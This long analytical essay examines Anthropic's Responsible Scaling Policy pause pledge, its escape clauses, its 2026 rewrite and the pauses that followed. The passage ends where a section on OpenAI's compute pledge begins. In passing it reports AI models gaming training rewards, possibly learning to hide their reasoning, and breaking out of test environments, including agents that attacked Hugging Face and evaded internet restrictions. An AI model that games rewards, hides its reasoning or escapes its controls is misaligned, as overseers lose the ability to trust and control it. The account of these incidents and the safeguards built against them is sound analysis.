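Anthropic planned to test for the next level's abilities every three months and whenever a model's *effective compute* grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in methods. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger the warning, but it would be tested again by 396, which leaves time to stop before 600.

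If a test gave a warning and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if the test turned out to be too cautious, but only after writing better tests and updating the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay suspended until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down its weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

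### The wording of the pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic worded the pledge in two ways. In one passage it wrote that following the safety levels "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of models, or to delay releasing them, whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures. In another it wrote, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures". Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, describes what Anthropic dropped in 2026 as "implied unilateral commitments". The first passage partly supports that description, but the second makes the commitment explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the RSP as protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable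 aspect.

The 2023 pledge had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to prevent it. Losing ground to a commercial competitor would not have qualified. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic also said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make one from its own acceptable.

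The amendment clause was broader, allowing Anthropic to change any part of the policy if its board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic had to publish a change before acting on it. The company expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting the tests.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced much of this system. It set *capability thresholds* and the stronger *required safeguards* a model would need if it crossed one. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic would treat a model as having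 crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

In the opening of the new version, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model until it had adequate safeguards. But a pause was now further down the list of remedies. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until it met the security standard. Anthropic replaced its promise to manage its finances to allow for a pause with promises to rehearse pausing and to warn "internal stakeholders" that a pause might happen.

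| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic might loosen its safeguards | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state bringing on a global catastrophe | If another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and so seriously endangers the world |
| What it must do in that case | Consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
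| Who may change the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, in consultation with the trust |
| What it told readers to expect of changes | Mostly incremental ones | Nothing about their size |

The wider escape clause was the most important change to the pledge. Under version 2.0, an ordinary commercial rival could release Anthropic from its safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. The company had rejected similar reasoning a year earlier. Yet it put the new clause in a footnote to the section on amendments, and the changelog, which describes "the most notable changes", does not mention it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, repeated the opening sentence about a public commitment, so anyone who read only the summary would have had no reason to think the pledge had become conditional.

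GovAI concluded that the footnote made all of the old commitments conditional in principle. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced the old policy, described it as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The company's own summary left out the exception and described the pledge much as its critics had.

### What listeners understood

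The critic on LessWrong who recalled more than a dozen assurances from Anthropic employees had gone to them because he thought the company had broken an earlier promise not to push forward the state of the art in AI, rather than to ask about pausing. Many of the employees denied that it had. In almost every conversation, he wrote, they contrasted that vague promise, if it had ever existed, with the RSP, an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. They told him that the RSP tied Anthropic to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew tie him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

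His account relies on his own memory of private conversations, and he had become a severe critic of the company by the time he published it. But Karnofsky, who worked at Anthropic, did not dispute the general point in his reply. He had already written that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. He also wished the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment. GovAI likewise found that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic had failed to correct them.

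Karnofsky understood the pledge differently. In 2023 he had worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of such policies. He says the policies had three goals: to make companies work urgently on safety measures, try out practices that regulators could later require, and build agreement about the risks. A substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". METR's first post on the subject suggested that developers leave themselves some flexibility in case less cautious rivals rushed ahead. Developers who used that flexibility would have to tell their staff, their board and the authorities that they were doing so and that their scaling was no longer safe.

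The critic answered with a promise, in a report by Karnofsky on such commitments, that companies would delay development if they needed to. Karnofsky pointed out that he had also discussed escape clauses in the report, in case a less careful developer was about to overtake a company. The critic largely accepted this and said he had no complaint about what Karnofsky himself had told people. His complaint was that none of the employees had told him Anthropic would keep its policy only if others adopted similar ones. At most, they had said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more about what a good one looked like.

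Both men can therefore be right about what they heard. Karnofsky helped design a general type of policy that allowed a wide exception. Anthropic then published a version with a narrow one, and its employees described that version to outsiders. When the company widened the exception in October 2024, they apparently did not change their description. An outsider who wants to know what Anthropic promised has more reason to rely on the company's text and what its staff said than on the intentions of a designer who did not yet work there.

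Some people who understood the pledge never expected Anthropic to keep it. The GovAI analysis says its authors had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They had no prediction of a pause to give up in 2026, but they still saw some value in the pledge because it meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation.

### Whether a company can bind itself to a policy it may rewrite

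The critic also argued, more generally, that no one could ever have learned from the RSP when Anthropic would pause, because the condition that mattered was whether the company's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. If they did not, he said, they would change the policy. "That's not how commitments work," he wrote. He thought the company should have been honest and told people that it was making no promises and was publishing an internal document for transparency.

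Critics had quoted an earlier defence of the RSP by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. He replied that he had been answering a different objection, the claim that the policy did not specify when the company would pause. The policy did specify this, and he considered whether Anthropic might later change those conditions a separate matter. His reply is a fair defence of what he wrote, but it does not refute the critics' argument.

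Anthropic had still made a real commitment, even though it could change the policy. Its board had to approve any change, and the company had to publish the change before it took effect. If its safeguards were late, Anthropic could either pause or announce that it had changed the rule, but it would have broken its word by continuing to train and saying nothing. In the reputation model, this commitment ensures that outsiders find out about a change. Anthropic honoured it in February 2026 by publishing a new policy instead of quietly ignoring the old one.

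A duty to announce a change is much weaker than a duty to pause. Unlike Ulysses, who could not untie himself from the mast, Anthropic's board could change the pledge, and it had to consult the trust but did not need its consent. The board would be most tempted to use this power when a pause was about to become expensive, which is when outsiders would most want the pledge to hold. The critic is right to reject any claim that the RSP made a pause certain.

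Someone who read in 2023 that most updates would be incremental, and that Anthropic would make them as it learned more, could reasonably take the amendment clause as a power to improve the safeguards. A tenant whose lease lets the landlord update the house rules would likewise be surprised if the landlord used that power to double the rent. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that people had expected adjustments to the safety measures, not the removal of the whole "if-then" structure.

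Karnofsky disagreed. He replied that other large projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to a policy that could change only in its details. A new kind of risk management probably does need the freedom to change that much. But people who read the policy in 2023 had only Anthropic's sentence about incremental updates to go by, and nobody had told them what Karnofsky expected. People who first read it after October 2024 have a weaker case, because by then Anthropic had removed that sentence and added the footnote on competitors.

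Employees' statements also count. An employee who urges a worried outsider to hold the company to its policy invites that person to expect more than a notice that the policy has changed.

### Who relied on the pledge

The commenter who had expected only adjustments said the change broke a promise that many people had relied on, for example in choosing their careers. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but he was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important decisions because of it. He could not recall coming across a case firsthand. He had mostly seen people cite the quotation from Hubinger, who thought they were misreading it.

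Such cases are hard to find, partly because job interviews and private conversations leave little public trace, and partly because people who joined Anthropic in part for the pledge may still work there and have no wish to complain. But Karnofsky worked on the RSP full-time for more than a year, and he would probably have heard from some colleagues if many had taken their jobs because of it. So some people probably relied on the pledge in this way, but nobody has shown how many, or whether they would have chosen differently without it.

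The critic described a broader kind of reliance. Around 2023, people concerned about AI risk had to decide whether to press governments directly to slow AI development, or to build tests for dangerous capabilities and ask companies to commit to acting on the results. He guessed that the field moved about 60 percent of its talent and money to the second plan or others like it. Another participant thought he was overstating the shift, since many researchers had kept studying how to make models safer. A METR employee said only two or three of METR's current staff had come from full-time technical AI safety work. The critic replied with a list of names that he thought showed otherwise.

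If he is even roughly right, people gave up a demand for regulation partly because they trusted commitments like Anthropic's. It is less clear that they lost much. Karnofsky thinks pressing for regulation would have failed anyway, because he sees almost no sign that governments would have agreed to slow AI development. In 2023 the critic didn't expect much political support either, though he thinks there has since been slightly more than he predicted. Anthropic's pledge was also only one part of the plan these people relied on, which involved many companies and several governments.

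### The frontier promise that nobody wrote down

The earlier promise that the critic had argued about with employees never appeared in any policy. Several people believed that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capability, that is, release a model more capable than any already available.

The company's early conduct encouraged this belief. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports chief executive Dario Amodei's account that Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said the company had feared starting an arms race and that the decision had been "very commercially expensive". In a 2023 public statement of its views, Anthropic said it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

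At least three people reported getting a similar impression from the company's leadership:

- Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".
- The pseudonymous writer Gwern talked with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build models at the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first.
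- Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had the same impression, according to a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay gives this at second hand.

Others heard no such commitment. One Anthropic employee recalled that before joining, he had understood the strategy to be looser, with the company thinking carefully about when to release models. He said it had since become more definite, because Anthropic would now scale and release models only within the limits of the RSP. Another participant in the same discussion thought that until about mid-2022 the company really had intended to stay at the frontier without pushing it forward significantly, but that this changed in late 2022 or early 2023, perhaps after ChatGPT appeared and competition intensified.

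The disagreement became public in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3. The company said the models set "new industry benchmarks" and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. People who remembered the supposed promise asked whether Anthropic had broken it.

Some defenders denied that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. Anthropic had acknowledged in a footnote to its results that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4. One commenter compiled the figures and found that this version beat Opus on every test for which both had a score. Another conceded that Opus was well ahead on one benchmark of difficult science questions, but thought Anthropic could release a model comparable to one OpenAI had released a year earlier and still stay behind the frontier. This defence did not last, because later Claude models did push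 the frontier. It also did not address the critics' main question of whether Amodei had given an investor and the public different impressions of the company's plans.

Anthropic does not seem to have settled whether it ever committed to not advancing the frontier. Employees told a critic at a social event that this had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities for a time. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet later in 2024, another critic still complained that the company had not clarified what it had committed to, though he acknowledged that it had made no firm public commitment and might reasonably not consider itself bound.

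Listeners may have mistaken a description of strategy for a commitment. Other possible explanations are careless wording, a genuine change of plan, and deliberate deception. Nobody has published a record of the conversations, so there is little basis for choosing among these explanations. If Amodei was describing his intentions in 2022, then on Owens's account he was free to change them, but he owed a warning to anyone he knew was counting on them, and an investor who learns of the change from a launch announcement has not been warned.

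Because the promise was unwritten, nobody could quote it, and employees could deny that it had ever existed, which they could not do with the pause pledge. But it also had no escape or amendment clause, so Anthropic could not show that it had followed a proper procedure to change the promise. The promise never had formal status, yet the expectation lasted for years and lost Anthropic a little goodwill. When asked whether he would keep sharing research ideas with the company, one participant in the 2024 discussion said he would probably stop for a while and see how things went. Moskovitz's case is weaker evidence of reliance than it looks, because he did not say whether he had heard the assurance before he invested.

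The two promises also conflicted in spirit, because the RSP allowed Anthropic to build and release the most capable model in the world as long as its safeguards kept up. Employees who sent doubters to the RSP were offering them a written commitment in place of the unwritten one. This probably made some of those doubters angrier when Anthropic changed the written one too.

### What the pledge did inside the company

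Most of what outsiders know about the pledge's effects comes from Karnofsky, who began advising on how to carry out the policy about a year after its adoption and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is an interested party, both as an employee and as the husband of Daniela Amodei, one of the company's founders, and he gave this account while defending the version of the policy that replaced the pledge.

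The clearest success Karnofsky reports is in defending models against *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The ASL-3 standard required robust defences against certain dangerous uses, mainly making chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not be as robust as they are now without something very much like the RSP. Anthropic's researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that screen for dangerous exchanges, largely because of pressure from the policy.

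Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners who offered Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. These people worked in different departments and did not all agree about the danger. According to Karnofsky, the RSP gave them a common goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's authority to follow up on it kept it from getting lost among other priorities.

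Anthropic put these protections into effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer rule this out, which was sufficient under version 2.0. The policy worked as written, but the pause was not tested because the safeguards were ready.

Karnofsky says the policy's designers expected a company to work hard on safety because it would be "embarrassing to fall short" of a standard it had publicly set itself, and that they never relied on ironclad commitments. As an example, he says that after the activation Anthropic published a report explaining how it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when colleagues have proposed weakening a safeguard or granting an exemption, someone has often objected that the company would have to explain the change in its next update, which makes people hesitate even though nothing forbids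 the change.

In 2023 Anthropic had emphasised a different incentive. It wrote that the threat of a pause would encourage the company to solve safety problems "as a means of unlocking further scaling". A company that drops its pause pledge removes that incentive, but it can keep the incentive to avoid embarrassment by publishing goals and reporting on them. In the case of the classifiers, staff may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or they may have believed that Opus 4 could not go on sale until the classifiers worked. Karnofsky's account supports the first explanation, and his new version preserves that incentive.

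Comparing Anthropic with leading developers that never made such a pledge would help, but few remain, because eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to GovAI. Karnofsky is unsure whether the defences against jailbreaks deserved all the effort they received. He makes the narrower claim that the policy got Anthropic to do something difficult that it would otherwise have done badly, which he was well placed to judge.

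He thinks the RSP's effect on security was mixed. It led Anthropic to expand its security work, which he considers good, and to focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow down a thief. He is less sure that this was the best use of the effort. Staff also disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard required something achievable but not very ambitious, or something ambitious that was, in his opinion, out of reach.

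The higher levels caused the most trouble. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People in the company generally took the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. An employee who concluded that a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have been calling for a halt to the company's main business, and Karnofsky thinks this distorted how staff assessed the risks. By his account, the pledge worked well while the company could meet its terms by working harder, but became harmful once meeting them would have required a pause.

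## What happened after Anthropic dropped the pause pledge

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The company feared having to pause while less careful competitors carried on. It conceded that no model had yet forced it to do so, but thought this likely enough to prepare for.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's previous policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still opened with the public commitment not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) omits that sentence. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list on its own.

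Anthropic's own plans differ most from its recommendations for the industry when it comes to the more dangerous models. If a model could help a team of experts make new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections, such as the classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, to more uses of the model. It recommends that the industry go further and secure such models even against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

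Two promises to delay remain in an appendix. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic first defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with careless competitors, which is when a pause would hurt it most.

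The main additions are Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether their benefits justify it. If Anthropic defends going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The company must bring in outside reviewers only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The Roadmap lists safety goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. The company describes them as public goals and "not hard commitments".

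Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by 8 July. According to Anthropic, readers had found parts of version 3.0 unclear, so in April it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes slightly further and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where the policy did not require a pause. This promises only that Anthropic would think about pausing, which any company is free to do, but Anthropic evidently did not want people to conclude that it had given up pausing altogether.

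The other revisions strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular security clearance, and promised them to at least 200 employees instead.

Anthropic also redefined the threshold for AI that automates research. Under the old policy, the lower of two thresholds was the ability to do all the work of one entry-level researcher. A model now crosses the single remaining threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. For example, if a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, a ninefold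 gain, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. The threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace of progress the same.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue, it says, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic gave three other reasons in its announcement.

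The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company took precautions in these cases, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

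Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND calls its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Only part of this was new information. In the same announcement, Anthropic says it recognised at the outset that some later safeguards would probably be "difficult or impossible" to achieve alone. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. After 2023 it learned that the tests were inconclusive and that help was not coming. On Scanlon's account of promising, a difficulty that the promisor foresaw is a poor excuse, and Anthropic had not told the public in 2023 that its pledge depended on governments. The survey respondents who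 forgave presidents who cited new information might therefore accept Anthropic's point about testing more readily than its point about competitors.

GovAI adds Karnofsky's point that the threat of a pause discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Under the old policy, crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a full case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had voluntarily written a report on those risks for Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 then removed the threshold, which ended both the pressure distorting the staff's decision and an obligation that Anthropic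 was close to incurring.

If the old triggers had discouraged candour, Anthropic should have become more candid without them, and there is some sign that it did. Its Risk Report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an internal model more capable than any it had released. But the higher estimate did not oblige the company to stop anything, so it had little to lose by publishing it.

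The same report contained a more embarrassing disclosure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in which contractors' conversations were not screened by the classifiers, which are among the safeguards Anthropic said it was keeping. The old policy was still in force for about nine of those months, so the pause pledge had not prevented the gap. The gap may not have broken that policy, which since 2024 had allowed access controls and monitoring in place of the full protections for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. Even so, Anthropic would have looked better if it had left the gap out of the report.

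### How people reacted

On the day of the release, Karnofsky predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". Semafor's headline presented the change as Anthropic easing its restrictions to avoid slowing down, which was accurate but left out the new reporting duties.

Mowshowitz had accused the company of breaking its promises, but in a second post he set the old policy aside and assessed version 3.0 as a new document. He saw flexibility as its basic design principle, so he paid less attention than usual to the exact wording. He still thought the policy, the Roadmap and the Risk Reports would have some influence on what Anthropic did.

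GovAI's analysts later changed their minds, but their initial reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable and then justified a release would cause much less alarm.

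They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and offer something in return. They preferred the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain commitments it will not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally.

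This is a good argument about what Anthropic should have done in February 2026, given that it was not going to pause. It does not address the complaints of people about what employees told them in 2023 and 2024, since a company can be right to abandon a promise and still have wronged those who believed it. GovAI's analysts partly grant this, writing that some people had lost trust in Anthropic and might reasonably doubt its new commitments, and that regaining that trust would depend on how the company carried out the new policy.

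They also thought that Anthropic could have made firmer commitments without giving up much, for instance by promising a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals. They argued that a company which blames a collective action problem ought to push harder for regulation. Anthropic later did more of this. In November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, independent testing and limits on the speed of AI development.

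### What the reversal cost

Applying the reputation model here means estimating L, the yearly loss from broken trust. The critics' loss of trust is well documented, but it is much harder to show that Anthropic lost money, staff or political support because it broke the pledge.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares after it dropped the pledge. According to Eadicicco, the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company reached a value of $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. We cannot tell what it would have been worth with the pledge still in force. Some investors may even have found the company more attractive without a promise to stop developing its main product.

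Employees have more reason to care. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had recruited thousands of people, and that many had joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He tells these recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, so that those companies take an interest in the practice too. If he is right about why people join, a reputation for dropping safety commitments could hurt recruiting. But he did not say how many had joined because of the RSP, or whether recruiting had become harder.

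Jacob Coxon, a researcher, attracted a lot of attention when he resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits him with making safety concerns mainstream. But Coxon left more than six months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, during a crisis about AI models breaking into computer systems, so his resignation is weak evidence that dropping the pledge hurt the company.

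Politicians also pressed Anthropic over the break-ins that year. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it. This complaint was about detection, so it would have been just as strong if the old policy had still been in force.

GovAI's analysts feared the effect on other companies. Many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now use its reversal as an excuse to weaken them without adding any transparency. It would be difficult to prove that a company had done this, because every developer faces the competition that Anthropic cited. A rival that weakened its framework might have been copying Anthropic or responding to the same pressure.

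In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports. So OpenAI still took Anthropic's voluntary commitments seriously, or at least saw some advantage in matching them. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised both companies for the promise but wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thought the evaluators were getting useful access, but less than employees have, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

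### Whether Anthropic went on holding back

Anthropic interrupted its work several times in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and on Eadicicco's report for November. A *training environment* is a set of practice tasks on which a model earns rewards for good results.

| When | What Anthropic stopped, undid or delayed | The reason it gave |
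|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model | The model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks |
| April | Froze changes to its training environments for about a month and paused most new product features | Flawed environments were appearing faster than staff could check them, and security was falling behind |
| Summer | Paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Its models had entered real computer systems without authorisation |
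| November | Paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of the next one by six weeks | Safety and security work needed time to keep up |

These interruptions were limited. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of the training it paused in the summer and all its cyber evaluations, and it kept updating its Mythos and Fable models during the autumn. But in spring the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and Amodei said in November that holding back new models had led to "costly delays".

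The old pledge would probably not have required any of this, because its thresholds concerned weapons of mass destruction and automated research. As GovAI notes, the old policy named cyber operations only as a capability under assessment. In the summer incidents, models being tested without their usual cyber safeguards reached the internet, in most cases because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left a test environment connected. The November delay did not follow a failed test either, since Amodei called it proactive and said it was not a response to a particular risk. Someone who knew only the old policy's opening sentence might still see these pauses as Anthropic keeping its word.

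In its August post, Anthropic attributed the summer's measures to the incidents and did not mention the RSP. The order of events supports this explanation. According to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It then found the incidents and paused the work that had led to them.

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it paused training without ever having made Anthropic's pledge. In July, its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, after another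 agent evaded its restrictions on internet use, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation that let its most capable models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October.

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped similar work in the same weeks after similar accidents, but only Anthropic had made the pledge. The accidents are therefore a much better explanation for the summer pauses than the pledge, which Anthropic had withdrawn in February. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had its own framework, which Anthropic describes as broadly similar. OpenAI's accident was also more serious, so it may have had stronger reasons to stop.

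The April freeze is harder to attribute to accidents, because Anthropic had not yet noticed any. The company says it was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and that it had sometimes mistakenly trained models on their own written reasoning, which might teach them to hide what they are doing. During the freeze it found problems in more than a tenth of the environments it was using. A company would want to fix these for commercial reasons as well as for safety, because a model that learns to cheat on its tasks is a worse product.

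In September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve model capabilities more slowly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI had begun to help build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also cited its own incidents in explaining its support for coordinated pacing. Pressure for such a statement was already considerable, since some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its staff had signed a letter asking for more coordination on pace, and Coxon had just resigned. Amodei was not trying to please the White House, since President Trump opposed a slowdown.

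The planned share sale is another possible motive. Outlook India points out that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft with American securities regulators when the essay appeared, and Alberto mentions that some readers dismissed the essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". A reputation for caution may well appeal to investors who worry about a disaster. But this motive fits the November pause less well, because Amodei announced the pause eleven days after the shares began trading. By then the company had already sold the shares, and its new shareholders would bear the cost of the delays.

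Anthropic argued in February that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but in November it held back models alone. The February argument therefore needs some qualification, though it is compatible with the November decision if the length of the pause is what matters. Karnofsky had worried about a halt that might last for years, whereas a leading company is unlikely to lose its place by delaying for six weeks. The November delay also suggests that Anthropic could have kept some kind of unilateral pledge, such as one to delay a release by up to two months if its safeguards were late.

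The old policy may still have had an indirect effect. If it attracted employees who care about safety, they would have pressed for caution in 2026 even without the pledge. It also led Anthropic to build its classifiers, and in August the company used the same method to detect models trying to escape a test. The policy would then have influenced conduct through these employees and tools, without anyone feeling bound by the withdrawn promise. The available evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the policy from the character of the company that chose to write it.

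Anthropic's actions under the new policy are easier to trace to a written document. By early April, it had launched the security research projects listed in its first Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, it also completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers. In both cases, Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. On 19 October it added a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Goals that Anthropic expressly declined to call commitments have so far guided its work at least as visibly as the pause pledge did, but none of them requires it to pause.

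Amodei came close to renewing the pledge in November. He called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed AI could be built safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained why he would notice if he were wrong, or why he would then stop. The 2023 policy had at least specified tests and a procedure for changing them, while the new assurance depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. The critic on LessWrong had argued that, in practice, the old policy also depended on what they believed.

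## OpenAI's 20 percent computing pledge and its use in lawsuits

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge looked easier to check than Anthropic's because it specified a figure, 20 percent of its computing power. Ten months later the company disbanded the team that was supposed to receive that computing power, and people familiar with the team's work told a reporter that OpenAI had never provided it. One man has since asked a federal court to order the company to reinstate the pledge. Other plaintiffs have used different OpenAI statements as evidence that it deceived the public or took too little care.

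### What OpenAI pledged

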